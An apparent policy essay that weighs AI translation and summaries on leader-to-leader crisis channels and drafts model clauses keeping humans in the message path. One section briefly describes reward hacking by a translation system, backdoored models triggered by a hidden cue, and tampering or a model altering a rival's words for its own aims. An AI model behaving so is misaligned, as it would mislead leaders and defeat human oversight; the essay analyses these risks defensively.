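Most of these rows concern translation out of English, but the Pentagon's translators translate into English. In the 2023 result for Chinese into English, raters marked at least one error in 87% of the human-translated segments. Neither paper compares human and machine translation from Russian into English, the direction that matters most for the Washington–Moscow link.

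The human translators in these contests were professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues caution that their work did not necessarily get the checking that a sworn translation gets, and that the raters' own preferences in style and vocabulary may have affected the scores. The texts were opinion columns, social media threads, transcribed video clips and amateur fiction, which are very different from diplomatic messages. Style may matter a good deal in a crisis message. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared translations in 54 languages and found that machines translate more literally than people do, although recent language models have narrowed the gap considerably. A stiff translation that stays close to the original is a fault in a novel but may be better for a conditional threat.

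The 2026 contest does not overturn the earlier results for Russian and Chinese. *In the Blind* (2026), written by a team that had entered the contest and recalculated the results from the published ratings, reports that human translation from scratch came first among 44 systems. But the contest included human translations in only six language pairs, none of them into Russian, Chinese or English. In three of the six, English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, people had already won in 2025.

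The paper's own machine translations scored 3.6 points below human ones on written material and 14.3 points below on spoken material. Some of them came from weaker models, so the gap exaggerates how far the best systems trail human translators. But leaders mostly talk by telephone, and results for written text may overstate how well a system would work on a call.

People can still find sentences that nearly every machine translation system gets wrong. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 such examples collected by volunteers, each with a rule stating what a correct translation must get right. An example counted only if all but two of the roughly ten systems shown to the contributor failed it. In one, an English sentence says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, and Google Translate, Gemini and GPT all produced Czech sentences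 about female nurses. The best model passes about 42% of the hardest examples and human translations pass nearly all of them, but the design guarantees the human result, because each contributor had to supply a translation that passed. When separate human raters scored a sample without seeing the rules, the gap shrank to four points, with people at 81 and the best model at 77.

Volunteers needed about ten attempts to find each valid example, so such sentences are uncommon but not rare. Language models do not seem to detect them. The average pass rate rose from 7% to 90% when Zouhar and colleagues showed models the human-written rules in advance, but only to 13% when the models had to write their own rules first.

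None of these contests tests summaries, although the submarine example suggests that summaries are where a leader could lose most. Translation contests treat a missing clause as an error, but a summary is meant to leave clauses out, so anyone testing summaries would first have to decide which omissions count as mistakes.

### Can software check the translation?

A government could use one program to translate messages and another to check the translations for mistakes. The evidence on automatic checking is mixed. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that finds translation errors as well as experts do at about a twentieth of the cost, and it includes new expert ratings of English–Russian translations. For Chinese into English, *Large Language Models as Annotators* found that the models were stricter than human raters and often more sensitive to subtle errors. *Large Language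 Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks models agree with people as well as people agree with each other, but this is a weak standard because the people often disagreed.

Other results are worse. Zouhar and colleagues found that AI judges, when asked for a general opinion, typically rated the failed translations in their collection as good. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that ranked human translation from scratch in the middle of the table, in the same 2026 contest where human raters ranked it first. The judge ranked machine drafts that people had corrected highest. The paper suggests that the judge may favour polish, or may tolerate text that closely follows the source's structure.

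Programs that score machine translations are particularly weak at detecting wrong names. Kim and colleagues replaced the names in reference translations with other names of the same kind, then scored machine translations against both versions. The two most reliable scoring programs gave the version with the wrong names a better score in about a quarter of cases, and an older program did so in 98%. All of them were much better at detecting an added or missing "not". An office that used such a score to compare a machine's translation with a human's might not notice that the two named different ports.

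### The case for letting software translate

The strongest argument against the rule is that it could give the president a slower and less accurate translation. If machines now outscore ordinary professionals at translating into Russian and Chinese, and probably match them into English, a ban on machine translation adds errors when they are most dangerous. Software takes seconds instead of minutes, works as well at four in the morning as at noon, and can translate the same message for every adviser at once.

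Better instructions could also deal with some of the dangers in the submarine message. A drafter knows that conditions, hedges and deadlines matter, and could tell the system to preserve all of them and flag every ambiguous word. Zouhar and colleagues' results only partly support this. Their human-written rules often contained the answer for one particular sentence, such as which meaning of a word was correct. A general instruction to be careful is closer to the rules the models wrote for themselves, which helped much less.

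This argument is mostly right about accuracy. No published study compares current models on diplomatic text with the certified translators who staff the Moscow link, and those translators may well be better than the ones in the WMT contests. But supporters of the rule who claim that machines translate badly are relying on a gap between human and machine translation that has closed or reversed in several of the languages that matter. The objection to summaries, however, applies even when they are accurate, as both summaries of the submarine message were.

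### Error, tampering and a model's own aims

Average accuracy measures ordinary error, which is one of three possible causes of an altered message and the only one that is routine in deployed systems. Google Translate passed roughly 2% of the difficult examples in tests by Zouhar and colleagues.

An outside party might tamper with translation software on a leader crisis channel. This is a conjecture, though a modest one, since intruders have altered other kinds of software that governments rely on. No such case is publicly known on a leader crisis channel, and people do the translating on the American end, so there has been no system there to attack. If there were one, an attacker would only need to change "may" to "can", which would look like a translator's choice. Authentication would not reveal the change, because the Russian text would have arrived intact from the right sender before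 the software translated it.

A translation model that subtly alters a rival's words to further its own aims is even more speculative. The nearest observed case in the translation literature is much milder. Kocmi and colleagues describe a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT that came first on automatic scores in every language pair but one. Human raters ranked it considerably lower overall, though they still placed it second in Russian and Chinese. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the gap may have arisen because the developers trained the system using automatic scores as the reward. If so, it learned to produce translations that score well rather than ones that serve readers, which is far from trying to start or prevent a war.

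All three causes could produce the same English sentence, so an official who discovered on Saturday that "may" had become "can" would have no quick way to tell an arbitrary choice between two dictionary meanings from an attack.

### Independence instead of accuracy

Supporters of the rule have a stronger argument than accuracy, which is that a human translator makes mistakes for different reasons than the software does. Suppose, for illustration, that a human translator distorts a condition in one message in fifty and a machine does so in one in two hundred. A second copy of the same machine would tend to mistranslate the same messages, so using it as a check would leave the rate close to one in two hundred. If a human translated the original separately, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, both would distort the condition in only one message in ten thousand.

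Real failures are partly related, since a difficult sentence is difficult for everybody, but copies of one model are far more alike than a person and a model. If a government used one model to translate the hotline message, summarise the intelligence reports and prepare the advisers' briefing, a single fault could appear in all three, and the president would take their agreement as confirmation. No such case is publicly known, and the risk depends on how widely a government adopts one system. Buying from several companies would help less than it seems to, because systems from both Google and OpenAI failed on the sentence about the nurses in the same way. The benchmark selects for shared failures, so it shows that they exist but not how often they occur in ordinary text.

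Testing might not reveal such a fault in advance. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models that behaved normally on ordinary prompts but differently when a particular cue appeared. Such a fault would be even harder to detect on a hotline, because real crisis messages are so rare that almost everything the system handled before the crisis would be a drill.

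Human translators are not perfectly independent either. The American translators take the same course, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit one of them. But a recruited translator could alter messages only on their own shift, and a colleague who reads the original can catch the change, whereas an attacker who corrupted a model used by the whole government could alter messages on every shift.

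The independence argument supports having a person translate directly from the original, without seeing a machine's draft first, but it does not justify keeping software away from the message altogether. In the invented example, the error rate was lowest when a human and a machine worked separately, not when a human worked alone. The 2026 ratings weakly suggest why the order matters. According to *In the Blind*, people who corrected an existing draft left fewer marked errors per segment than people who translated from scratch (0.81 against 1.22), but slightly more major ones (0.36 against 0.30). The difference in major errors is small and the texts were not all the same, but it is what one would expect if a fluent draft makes a serious mistake easier to miss.

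This is enough to justify a rule, mainly because the possible loss is so large and a leader's message is so short. The case against letting a machine's summary replace the message is the strongest. The case for requiring a human translation made without help from software is good, but the case against a machine translation that someone compares with the human one afterwards is weak.

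## Writing the rule: what is banned, what is allowed and in what order

A drafter who wants human translation and no machine summaries still has to decide whether AI may help write a message, analyse it after the leader has read it, or check a translator's work. There is little official text to copy. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have made no formal commitments even about that. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The model clauses in this section are an original draft of one such safeguard, and no government has proposed them.

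### Four strengths of rule

Suppose again that the submarine message reaches Washington at 2 a.m. on Friday, eight or nine hours before its deadline.

The strictest rule would ban AI at both ends, from the first draft in Moscow to the last piece of analysis in Washington. It would stop a drafting tool from changing "we may take measures" to "we will take measures" before the Russian president signed, but he reads the draft in his own language and can notice the stronger verb himself. In the hours before the deadline, analysts in Washington could not use a language model to search decades of Kremlin statements for *ответные меры* and see what Moscow did after using the phrase. Office programs increasingly include language models, so staff would also break such a broad ban without noticing.

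A ban that covered only the message path would let analysts use their tools again and would not restrict Russian drafting. It would still stop a machine from choosing "can" over "may" without comment, dropping the offer about the bombers, or rating the message "medium" and leaving it until 8 a.m. But it would not govern what else the president sees. An aide could give the president an AI profile that calls the Russian president a habitual bluffer, followed by the full message, without breaking the rule, because the program that wrote the profile never handled the message. An adviser could also paste a copy of the message into a chatbot while the president was getting out of bed, and lawyers could dispute whether the ban covered that copy.

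Both gaps close if the rule requires the president to read the full human translation before anyone uses AI to analyse it. The president would then learn that the Russian verb can mean "may" or "can" before hearing an AI analysis of which was intended. The analysts would have to wait, but sixty words take less than half a minute to read, so most of the delay is the time needed to wake the president. The requirement does not stop people from relying on AI summaries later, so everyone at a 9 a.m. meeting might be working from one.

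The last version lets AI into the message path to compare the human translation with the Russian and flag differences. Suppose a translator writes "by 18:00 on Friday" and leaves out "Moscow time". The program flags the sentence, and a colleague restores the words so that the president does not mistake the deadline. To keep the program from supplying text, its designers could limit its output to a sentence number and a label from a fixed list, such as "number", "name", "condition", "strength" or "omission". With five labels and six sentences in the message, the program could raise only thirty different flags, and an attacker who controlled it could not insert a phrase into the English.

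An attacker could still make the program miss a real error, or raise so many false alarms that translators started ignoring them. Even without tampering, the program may not catch much, since AI judges have passed many bad translations in published tests. The government would also need to run the program on an isolated computer because the messages are secret.

The best choice for a state acting alone is the fixed order, with an optional second reader that never delays delivery. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, concludes that AI is most useful in narrow functions with redundancy and oversight built in, and the second reader fits that description. Two rivals writing a reciprocal rule might do better to leave the second reader out. "No AI until the leader has read it" is easy to explain, whereas a government that keeps a model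 in the translation room has to persuade the other side that the model only flags sentences.

### The clauses

> Clause 1. A leader is the holder of an office on the attached list, or whoever is lawfully carrying out that office's duties. A message that staff send or receive on a leader's behalf counts as the leader's own.

The rule lists offices because the neater definition of a leader, the person who can order a nuclear strike, does not fit every country. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that in India only a political council can authorise nuclear use. The rule's second sentence stops staff from evading it by writing to each other instead.

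> Clause 2. This rule covers every written message from one leader to another, with its attachments, whatever route it takes. Clause 7 covers calls.

Whether the clause applies depends on who is writing to whom, so it treats a letter sent through an embassy the same as one sent over the hotline. It doesn't cover the operators' own chat, nor does it cover speeches and social media posts, even those plainly aimed at the other leader.

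> Clause 3. The rule applies at all times, and nobody has to declare a crisis.

The rule should cover every message between leaders, not only those sent in a declared crisis. Someone would have to declare the crisis, and a president might hesitate if the other side could learn of the declaration and take it as a sign of preparation for war. The message that starts a crisis would also arrive before any declaration. Letting machines translate routine messages would save little work, because leaders rarely write to each other, and staff are more likely to carry out a procedure correctly at 2 a.m. if they follow it every time.

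> Clause 4. Staff give the leader the original and a complete translation together. If the leader does not read the translation, a person reads all of it aloud. Until the leader has read or heard the whole translation, staff provide no summary of the message and no AI-produced material about it or its sender. If minutes matter, someone who has read the original may first tell the leader what has happened, what the sender offers or demands, and by when.

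The last sentence allows the old American practice of phoning ahead with the gist of a message when disaster was close, if the account of that practice is right. Only a person who has read the original may do this, so a duty officer could not pass on a machine's version. The clause does not hold back a missile warning, since that is not material about the message. If Moscow attaches its own English translation, staff should label it and deliver it, but it cannot replace the American one, because nobody in Washington knows who or what produced it.

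> Clause 5. A certified human translator who works for the receiving government translates from the original, without seeing a machine translation, and notes any wording with more than one reasonable meaning. Once the translator has signed the text, a checking program may mark passages for a person to recheck. The program may not suggest wording or delay delivery.

If a person confirms an error after the text has gone to the president, staff send a correction with the changed words marked. A state that wants no AI used before the leader reads the message can delete the last two sentences.

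> Clause 6. From the moment the sending leader approves a message until the receiving leader has read or heard all of it, no machine-learning system except the checking program in clause 5 may translate, summarise, analyse, rewrite, rank or authenticate the message or any copy of it. No other software may change its words unless a person accepts each change.

This clause needs a usable definition of AI. Saltini separates rule-based software, which militaries have used in nuclear command systems since the Cold War, from basic machine learning and from deep learning, the technique behind language models. She argues that their risks are very different. The draft bans both kinds of machine learning, which is stricter than the risks require, because a small program that learned to sort email is much less opaque than a language model. But a duty officer can get a yes or no from a supplier on whether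 a program learned from examples, and could not easily judge whether that learning was basic or deep.

The clause names tasks rather than models because a list of banned models would be out of date within months. Perry World House argues that AI's military effects depend more on organisations than on what any single model can do, and that armed forces absorb the technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. A state that adopts the rule alone can apply clause 6 only to its own part of the path.

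> Clause 7. Each leader has a human interpreter on a call. During the call, no machine-learning system may translate, caption or alter what either leader says. A person writes the official record.

An interpreter on a call has no time to look anything up or add a note, so a call cannot be verbatim in the same way as a letter. The clause protects what the interpreter hears and leaves making the record to a person who can check the recording.

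> Clause 8. Staff keep the original message, every version of the translation and anything else the leader was given about the message. They log which people and programs handled the message, and when.

An official who found on Saturday that "may" had become "can" could then see whether the translator had signed "can" or somebody had changed it later. Congress may create a place to send such findings. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June 2026 would set up a repository of AI failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

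> Clause 9. Only the receiving leader may allow a machine translation, for one message at a time, when staff cannot reach a qualified translator soon enough. Staff label it as a machine translation and supply a human one as soon as they can. In the reply, the leader tells the sender that a machine translation was used.

A rule without exceptions would be harder to erode, but it would leave the president unable to read a message in Russian if an attack had cut off every translator. Giving only the leader the power to make exceptions stops a hurried duty officer from using it, and the last sentence lets the sender repeat anything important in simpler words. That sentence would also embarrass the receiving government somewhat, which should discourage casual use.

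### Borderline cases

Most disputes would be about ordinary software that nobody thinks of as an intermediary.

| Case | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Allowed if it follows fixed rules and a person makes each change; banned if it corrects by itself | Automatic correction can turn "nto" into "into" when the translator meant "not" |
| Term databases | Allowed if people wrote the entries and the program only looks them up | The translator still chooses the word |
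| Speech-to-text notes | Banned during a call; allowed afterwards as an index to the recording | A leader might rely on a wrong caption, but a note-taker can check an index |
| Noise suppression on a call | Allowed if it filters fixed frequencies; banned if it uses machine learning | A trained system guesses which sounds are speech and may remove a quiet word |
| Live translation built into phones | Banned | It does the interpreter's job |
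| Notification summaries built into phones | Banned on every device that receives alerts about leader messages | The summary may be the first thing the leader sees |
| AI-drafted outgoing messages | Allowed until the leader approves the text | The leader can read the draft and change it |
| AI briefing on the sender, just before the message | Banned until the leader has read the message | It shapes how the leader reads every hedge |
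| Spam and malware filters | Machine-learning filters allowed only if they work on network traffic and can do no more than alert a person | A filter that holds a message for inspection has ranked it |

Notification summaries are the easiest to overlook, because nobody has to decide to use them. A duty officer might follow clause 4 and text the national security adviser, "Moscow has lost a submarine, may be an accident, offers to keep bombers at base if we let rescue ships in by 11." The adviser's phone could shorten this to "Moscow loses submarine, sets 11:00 deadline", which omits the possible accident and the offer. The safest alert has fixed wording and includes nothing from the message itself, such as "A message has arrived. Call the Situation Room."

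The rule bans noise suppression on leaders' calls, even though most people on video calls use it without harm. Leaders rely on an interpreter, who is working in a second language and may not notice that the software has removed a short word such as *не* ("not"). If nobody can follow the call without the software, the leaders should switch to writing.

Allowing AI-drafted messages is harder to defend. If both governments used them, each leader could receive a perfect translation of words that the other had signed but not written. The draft rule allows them because aides have always written leaders' messages, and because the other side could never tell whether an AI had written one. But the president should approve the exact text that is sent, so if a program polishes a sentence after approval, the president has to approve the message again.

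The rule bans AI briefings about the sender but allows human ones, because the president can ask a human expert which past crises an opinion rests on. This is a judgement call, since an expert's opinion can also prejudice a reader. A stricter drafter could hold back both kinds of briefing until the president has read the message.

Whether the rule should allow some AI tools depends on when they are used, because the same tool can be dangerous before the leader reads the message and harmless an hour later. Sorting uses into categories such as "prohibited" and "high impact", as Liang describes Biden's 2024 framework doing, therefore does not work well for messages.

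### Existing human-in-the-loop language

The nearest official wording is the promise in Biden's framework to keep a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. The framework repeated this promise from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that France, the United Kingdom and the United States used similar words in a 2022 UN working paper without mentioning AI. Su and colleagues found that states have not fully specified which actions this wording covers.

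The draft covers every leader message because, if it covered only "critical" ones, an agency could decide that a polite message about a missing submarine does not qualify. The phrase "in the loop" is also vague. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) explains that it historically meant people who checked and analysed what the warning systems reported, dealt with faults and made the launch decision. A duty officer who forwards three lines written by a machine does none of this but is still, in a loose sense, in the loop. Clause 5 therefore specifies what a person must do and which text they must work from.

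The draft also avoids two terms that rivals would interpret differently. One is NC3, which in China refers mainly to software for command systems, according to Su and colleagues, while the American definition covers a whole set of infrastructures. The other is "meaningful human control". In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia called any notion of "meaningful" control inappropriate, and the United States prefers to speak of human judgement. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The Senate committee's bill is meant to clarify it with provisions on supervision, means of intervention and records. The bill would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from handling what the president reads before making that decision.

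The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states that AI should not compromise "the validation of communications from command authorities". This most naturally refers to a country's own commanders, whose orders missile crews have to authenticate, and not to a foreign president. The same section supports using AI to strengthen the security of strategic communications. Encode, the advocacy group that helped to write the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in those communications. A rule for the message path would therefore be stricter than the law, and the rule's drafters should say so. Software that watches the network for intruders and alerts a person would satisfy both the rule and the law.

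A president could adopt the draft by directive, but the next president could drop it. In June 2026, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that rescinded and replaced the one Biden had issued less than twenty months earlier, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* says the new memorandum revoked certain Biden-era restrictions. Biden's White House wrote the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) to meet a requirement in the old memorandum, so the framework's promise about informing the president may no longer bind agencies. A statute would last longer, though Congress would have to debate in public how the president receives messages.

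SIPRI (2025) urges governments to go beyond the "human in the loop" idea and specify exactly how much control they require. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a numerical standard, a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch. Such a number would not help with leader messages, because real ones are too rare to show whether a state was meeting it. The draft therefore regulates procedure instead.

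Some ambiguities carry over into the draft. Two competent translators can disagree about whether a translation is complete, for example when one leaves out a courtesy that has no English equivalent. A translator who privately looks up a phrase on a phone may get an answer from a language model without knowing it. "AI-produced material" in clause 4 is as hard to define as "informing". An analyst's paper that cites one machine-translated newspaper article should not count, and a paper that a model wrote and an analyst signed should, but many papers fall between these.

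One older objection mostly doesn't apply to the draft. According to Su and colleagues, officials from countries without nuclear weapons worried that promising human control might make human decisions to use the weapons look legitimate. That concern led the United States to drop the promise from a declaration on military AI in 2023. The draft never mentions a decision to use nuclear weapons, so those countries would have less reason to oppose it.

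### If the leader reads only an aide's summary

A president who receives the full text can still ask an aide what it says. The aide might answer, "They want their rescue ships let through by this morning, or they'll respond." An aide has some advantages over a machine, since the president can ask what else the message contained, and one aide's mistake won't be repeated in every other briefing across the government. But this answer leaves out the bombers and the possible accident, just as a machine's summary might.

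Clause 4 answers part of this objection by requiring someone to read the translation aloud if the president won't read it, which would take about half a minute for the submarine message. When the president approves a reply, an aide could also go through each condition, offer and deadline in the translation and ask whether the reply deals with it. This would help even a president who had ignored the text, because the aide would bring up the bombers again before the reply went out.

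No rule can force a president to pay attention. If the president refuses to hear the message, the draft only ensures that the advisers have a full translation and can object when somebody misdescribes it. That is less than the rule promises, but more than they would have if the only English version were a three-line summary. An aide might also use a chatbot to prepare a spoken summary. Clause 6 forbids this, but it would appear in the log only if the aide reported it or used a government computer.

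### The intelligence picture around the message

The other, more serious objection is that AI could still mislead a president without anyone breaking any of the clauses. Suppose an AI system that analyses satellite images wrongly reports that Russian bombers are leaving their bases. The president then reads an accurate translation of the Russian president's promise that they will stay there, and concludes that the promise is a lie.

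Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the most consequential risks may come from AI changing what commanders believe to be true, rather than from giving it authority over weapons. A year earlier he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state meant to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. Leaders might not know it was there. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

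A rule that covers only messages leaves most of AI's influence on the president's understanding of a crisis untouched, and its supporters should not claim otherwise. Extending the ban to intelligence would not be practical, because people could not look through every satellite image without software.

The objection also supports the narrow rule. If AI has shaped nearly everything else on the president's desk, a message that no AI has touched is one of the few things the president can compare it with. The Arms Control Association has proposed a similar barrier, in which a person carries results from early-warning systems to the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a fault in one cannot pass directly to the other. A message is a weaker check because it comes from a rival who may be lying, so it cannot prove the satellite analysis wrong. But after reading the sentence about the bombers,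 the president knows to ask whether a person has looked at the images of those bases.

Shanahan has also suggested a modest remedy. At a minimum, he wants leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. The draft could apply this to anything that accompanies a leader's message:

> Clause 10. Anyone who gives the leader an assessment relevant to a message must say which of its main claims depend on AI and whether a person has checked the evidence for those claims.

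This would work only if analysts labelled their claims before a crisis because, as Shanahan warns, there may be no time during one to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. If every paper carries the same warning, a president will soon stop reading it, so the clause covers main claims rather than whole documents. An analyst with eight hours before the Moscow deadline could trace the report about the bombers back to the images, but with only ten minutes left, the president would know only that nobody had checked it.

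## Human translation around the clock and the minutes it takes

The draft rule requires a certified translator to be on duty whenever a leader's message might arrive, which means around the clock. The United States has staffed its link with Moscow this way for decades, so a drafter can estimate fairly well how much the requirement would cost in salaries and how many minutes translation would take.

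### The desk that already exists

In *The Hotline*, Richardson (2009) interviewed Craig Bell, the link's chief translator from 2004 to 2008. A translator and a communicator, who runs the equipment, share each eight-hour shift and test the link every hour. If Moscow sends a new test text, the translator on duty translates it into English, the translator on the next shift reviews the translation, and the chief certifies it. These duties fill less than a quarter of a typical shift. The translators spend most of the rest practising with Russian news, visiting teachers from the military language school and, on nights and weekends, Russian films.

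The test texts are deliberately bland. On opening day in 1963, the Americans sent the sentence about the quick brown fox, and the Soviet operators replied with a poetic description of the sun setting over Moscow, according to Crypto Museum. In the U.S. Army's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*, a man who once worked on the American side said he had sent passages from a geography schoolbook to avoid propaganda or anything offensive. Such passages teach translators little about veiled threats, so Bell made their training harder. He judged that official crisis messages stay within level three of the US government's five-level language scale, and he gave his translators texts at or just above their own level.

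The duty translator's first draft of a real message goes to the president as soon as it is ready. Other translators can check it afterwards, but the first English text depends on one person.

Dictionaries are a small practical problem for the rule. In the late 1990s the desk relied on bound dictionaries that were often out of date. Later, the desk's network filters sometimes blocked Yandex, a Russian search engine, and Multitran, an online dictionary, until Bell obtained a separate internet connection. Since an online search can now return a machine translation that no one asked for, the desk would need its own stored dictionaries and a searchable collection of past Russian statements.

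### A second translator and a list of disputed words

Clause 5 requires only one translator. A stronger desk would have two, and could work like this:

1. The operator gives the original to two translators in separate rooms.
2. The first translator reads it straight into English, which is called a sight translation. Staff deliver this complete but unpolished text at once, labelled "first version", with the original attached.
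3. Both translators write out a full translation without seeing the other's work.
4. They compare the two versions sentence by sentence. Where the meaning differs and they cannot quickly agree, both readings go on a list.
5. Staff deliver the compared text, with the list and with every change from the first version marked.

For the message about the lost submarine, the list would probably have two entries: whether Moscow "may" or "can" respond, and whether its ships are coming to rescue or to salvage. The list should leave out differences of style, because a president is unlikely to read twenty entries. The translators should not blend their versions, because a compromise between "may" and "can" would be a third wording that neither translator believes is right.

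At the illustrative rate used earlier, each of two translators would distort a condition in one message in fifty. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would distort the same condition in only one message in 2,500, and comparing their versions would expose the other cases. But translators who took the same course share habits. If half of one translator's distortions also appeared in the other's version, the second translator would only halve the rate of undetected distortions, to one message in a hundred.

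When the list contains a word that matters, the leader can ask the sender. Johnson did something similar in June 1967. According to Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation*, his advisers could not tell whether Moscow had really pressed Syria to accept a ceasefire, so they put a request for confirmation into his reply. Asking takes a full round trip and shows the sender where the reader is unsure. A blunt "Did you mean may or can?" also invites a proud leader to choose the tougher word. It would be better to state the milder reading, such as "We understand that you have not yet decided on a response," and ask for a correction if it is wrong.

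### Ten people for each language

A translator who works 40 hours a week and loses about 15% of them to leave, illness and courses is available for 34. Keeping one translator on duty for all 168 hours of the week therefore takes about five people (168 / 34 = 4.9), and keeping two on duty takes about ten. The Pentagon terminal has had six two-person teams with one translator each, which is slightly more translators than it needs to keep one on duty at all times. Adding a second translator to every shift would take about four more people.

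A Chinese desk of the same size would bring the total to twenty people. Assuming each person costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, the two desks would cost $4 million a year. That is unlikely to be the obstacle. It would be harder to find twenty people with the skill and the security clearance, and to keep them sharp through years in which almost nothing happens. Two translators on a shift could at least practise against each other, and the chief could use their disagreements over the test texts to judge how reliable they are.

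Keeping the second translator on call would be cheaper. The first version would arrive just as fast, but the compared version would have to wait for that translator to drive to the Pentagon. This would be adequate in a crisis lasting days, but would work less well if the duty translator fell ill or several messages came in one morning.

The wider pool of government linguists has been shrinking. The State Department announced 1,353 layoffs in July 2025, including 246 foreign service officers, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Fortune (2025) reported that the department had told Congress it would cut its staff in the United States by 18%. The NPR report *State Department staff brace for layoffs after Supreme Court decision* (Kelemen, 2025) warned that the cuts would mean losing experts with language and cultural skills. The National Language Service Corps, which the Defense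 Department launched in 2007 to lend volunteer linguists to other agencies, was due to close on 14 March 2026, according to *Dismantling the NLSC Threatens America's Language Readiness*, a Fair Observer opinion article opposing the closure.

None of these reports concerns the hotline's own translators, who belong to the military's Joint Staff, so they suggest only that the translators would have less help to call on, not that there are too few of them. During the war in Georgia in 2008, Bell and one colleague worked alternating twelve-hour shifts for about two weeks so that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could telephone his Russian counterpart at any time. Interpreting was not their job, but they were the only two people on their desk skilled enough to do it.

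### June 1967, minute by minute

War broke out between Israel and Egypt on 5 June 1967. At 7:47 a.m. Washington time that day, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent President Johnson the first substantive message on the hotline, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Until then the two sides had used it once a year for New Year's greetings, according to *Hot Line*, a page on The Liberty Incident, a website about the Israeli attack on an American ship that week. By 10 June they had exchanged twenty messages, nine of them from the Soviet side.

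American staff typed the times onto the messages, and State Department historians published the messages with these times in the official series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The intervals below come from the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, and from the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, which reprints the same volume.

| Soviet message (Washington time) | Minutes in transmission | From arrival to sight translation | From arrival to the president | From arrival to official translation |
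|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June, 7:47 a.m. | 12 | 6 | 16 | 129 |
| 6 June, 5:34 a.m. | 9 | 7 | 7 | 40 |
| 6 June, 6:07 p.m. | 3 | 2 | 5 | 28 |
| 7 June, 8:18 a.m. | 5 | 6 | 11 | 57 |
| 8 June, 9:48 a.m. | 27 | 13 | 16 | 140 |
| 8 June, 12:20 p.m. | 3 | 2 | 7 | 52 |
| 10 June, 8:48 a.m. | 4 | 8 | 13 | No time given |
| 10 June, 9:44 a.m. | 8 | 8 | 13 | No time given |
| 10 June, 11:31 a.m. | 3 | 6 | 9 | No time given |

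Johnson typically received a message eleven minutes after it arrived. In all six cases where the notes give a time for the written draft, he had the message before that draft was ready, so he must have started from the sight translation. Twice, on 5 June and on the morning of 8 June, his reply left Washington before the official translation existed. Bell's practice forty years later was much the same: a quick human translation came first and a careful one followed.

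The times are not exact to the minute. The president's diary records Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, reading part of the first message to Johnson by telephone at 7:57, two minutes before it officially arrived and eight minutes before it was translated. McNamara may have been reading while the machine was still printing, or the clocks may not have matched.

Messages to Moscow were delayed before transmission. In nine cases the notes record, to the minute, when Johnson approved a text and when the operators sent it. The typical gap was 17 minutes, and the longest was 38. Long texts also took time to transmit. Johnson's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* of 6 June, roughly 400 words long, took 22 minutes to reach Moscow.

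The most dangerous morning was 10 June, when Israeli forces were advancing in Syria. Kosygin wrote that if the fighting did not stop "in the next few hours", Moscow would have to make "an independent decision", and that a clash could bring "a grave catastrophe". He wanted to warn Israel that the necessary actions, "including military", would follow. The message was about 180 words long, and the sight translation was ready eight minutes after it arrived.

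Johnson was in the Situation Room with his advisers. After they heard the English version, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson checked the Russian text and confirmed that it contained the word "military". The CIA's director, Richard Helms, recalled this for Saunders in *Memorandum for the Record*, and Thompson gave Davis the same account. Later in the meeting, Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet to sail towards the eastern Mediterranean, knowing that Soviet submarines would report the turn. Thompson could check the wording because he read Russian and somebody had brought the original. A president who received only an English summary could not have asked for that check.

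By the times in the Office of the Historian's notes, the whole exchange that morning, three messages each way, lasted three hours and eleven minutes. For 137 of those minutes a Soviet message was in American hands without an answer on its way. Here is where they went:

| American step on 10 June | First message | Second | Third | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight translation | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 |
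| Delivery to Johnson | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Discussing and approving a reply | 25 | 45 | 11 | 81 |
| Getting the approved reply onto the line | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 |

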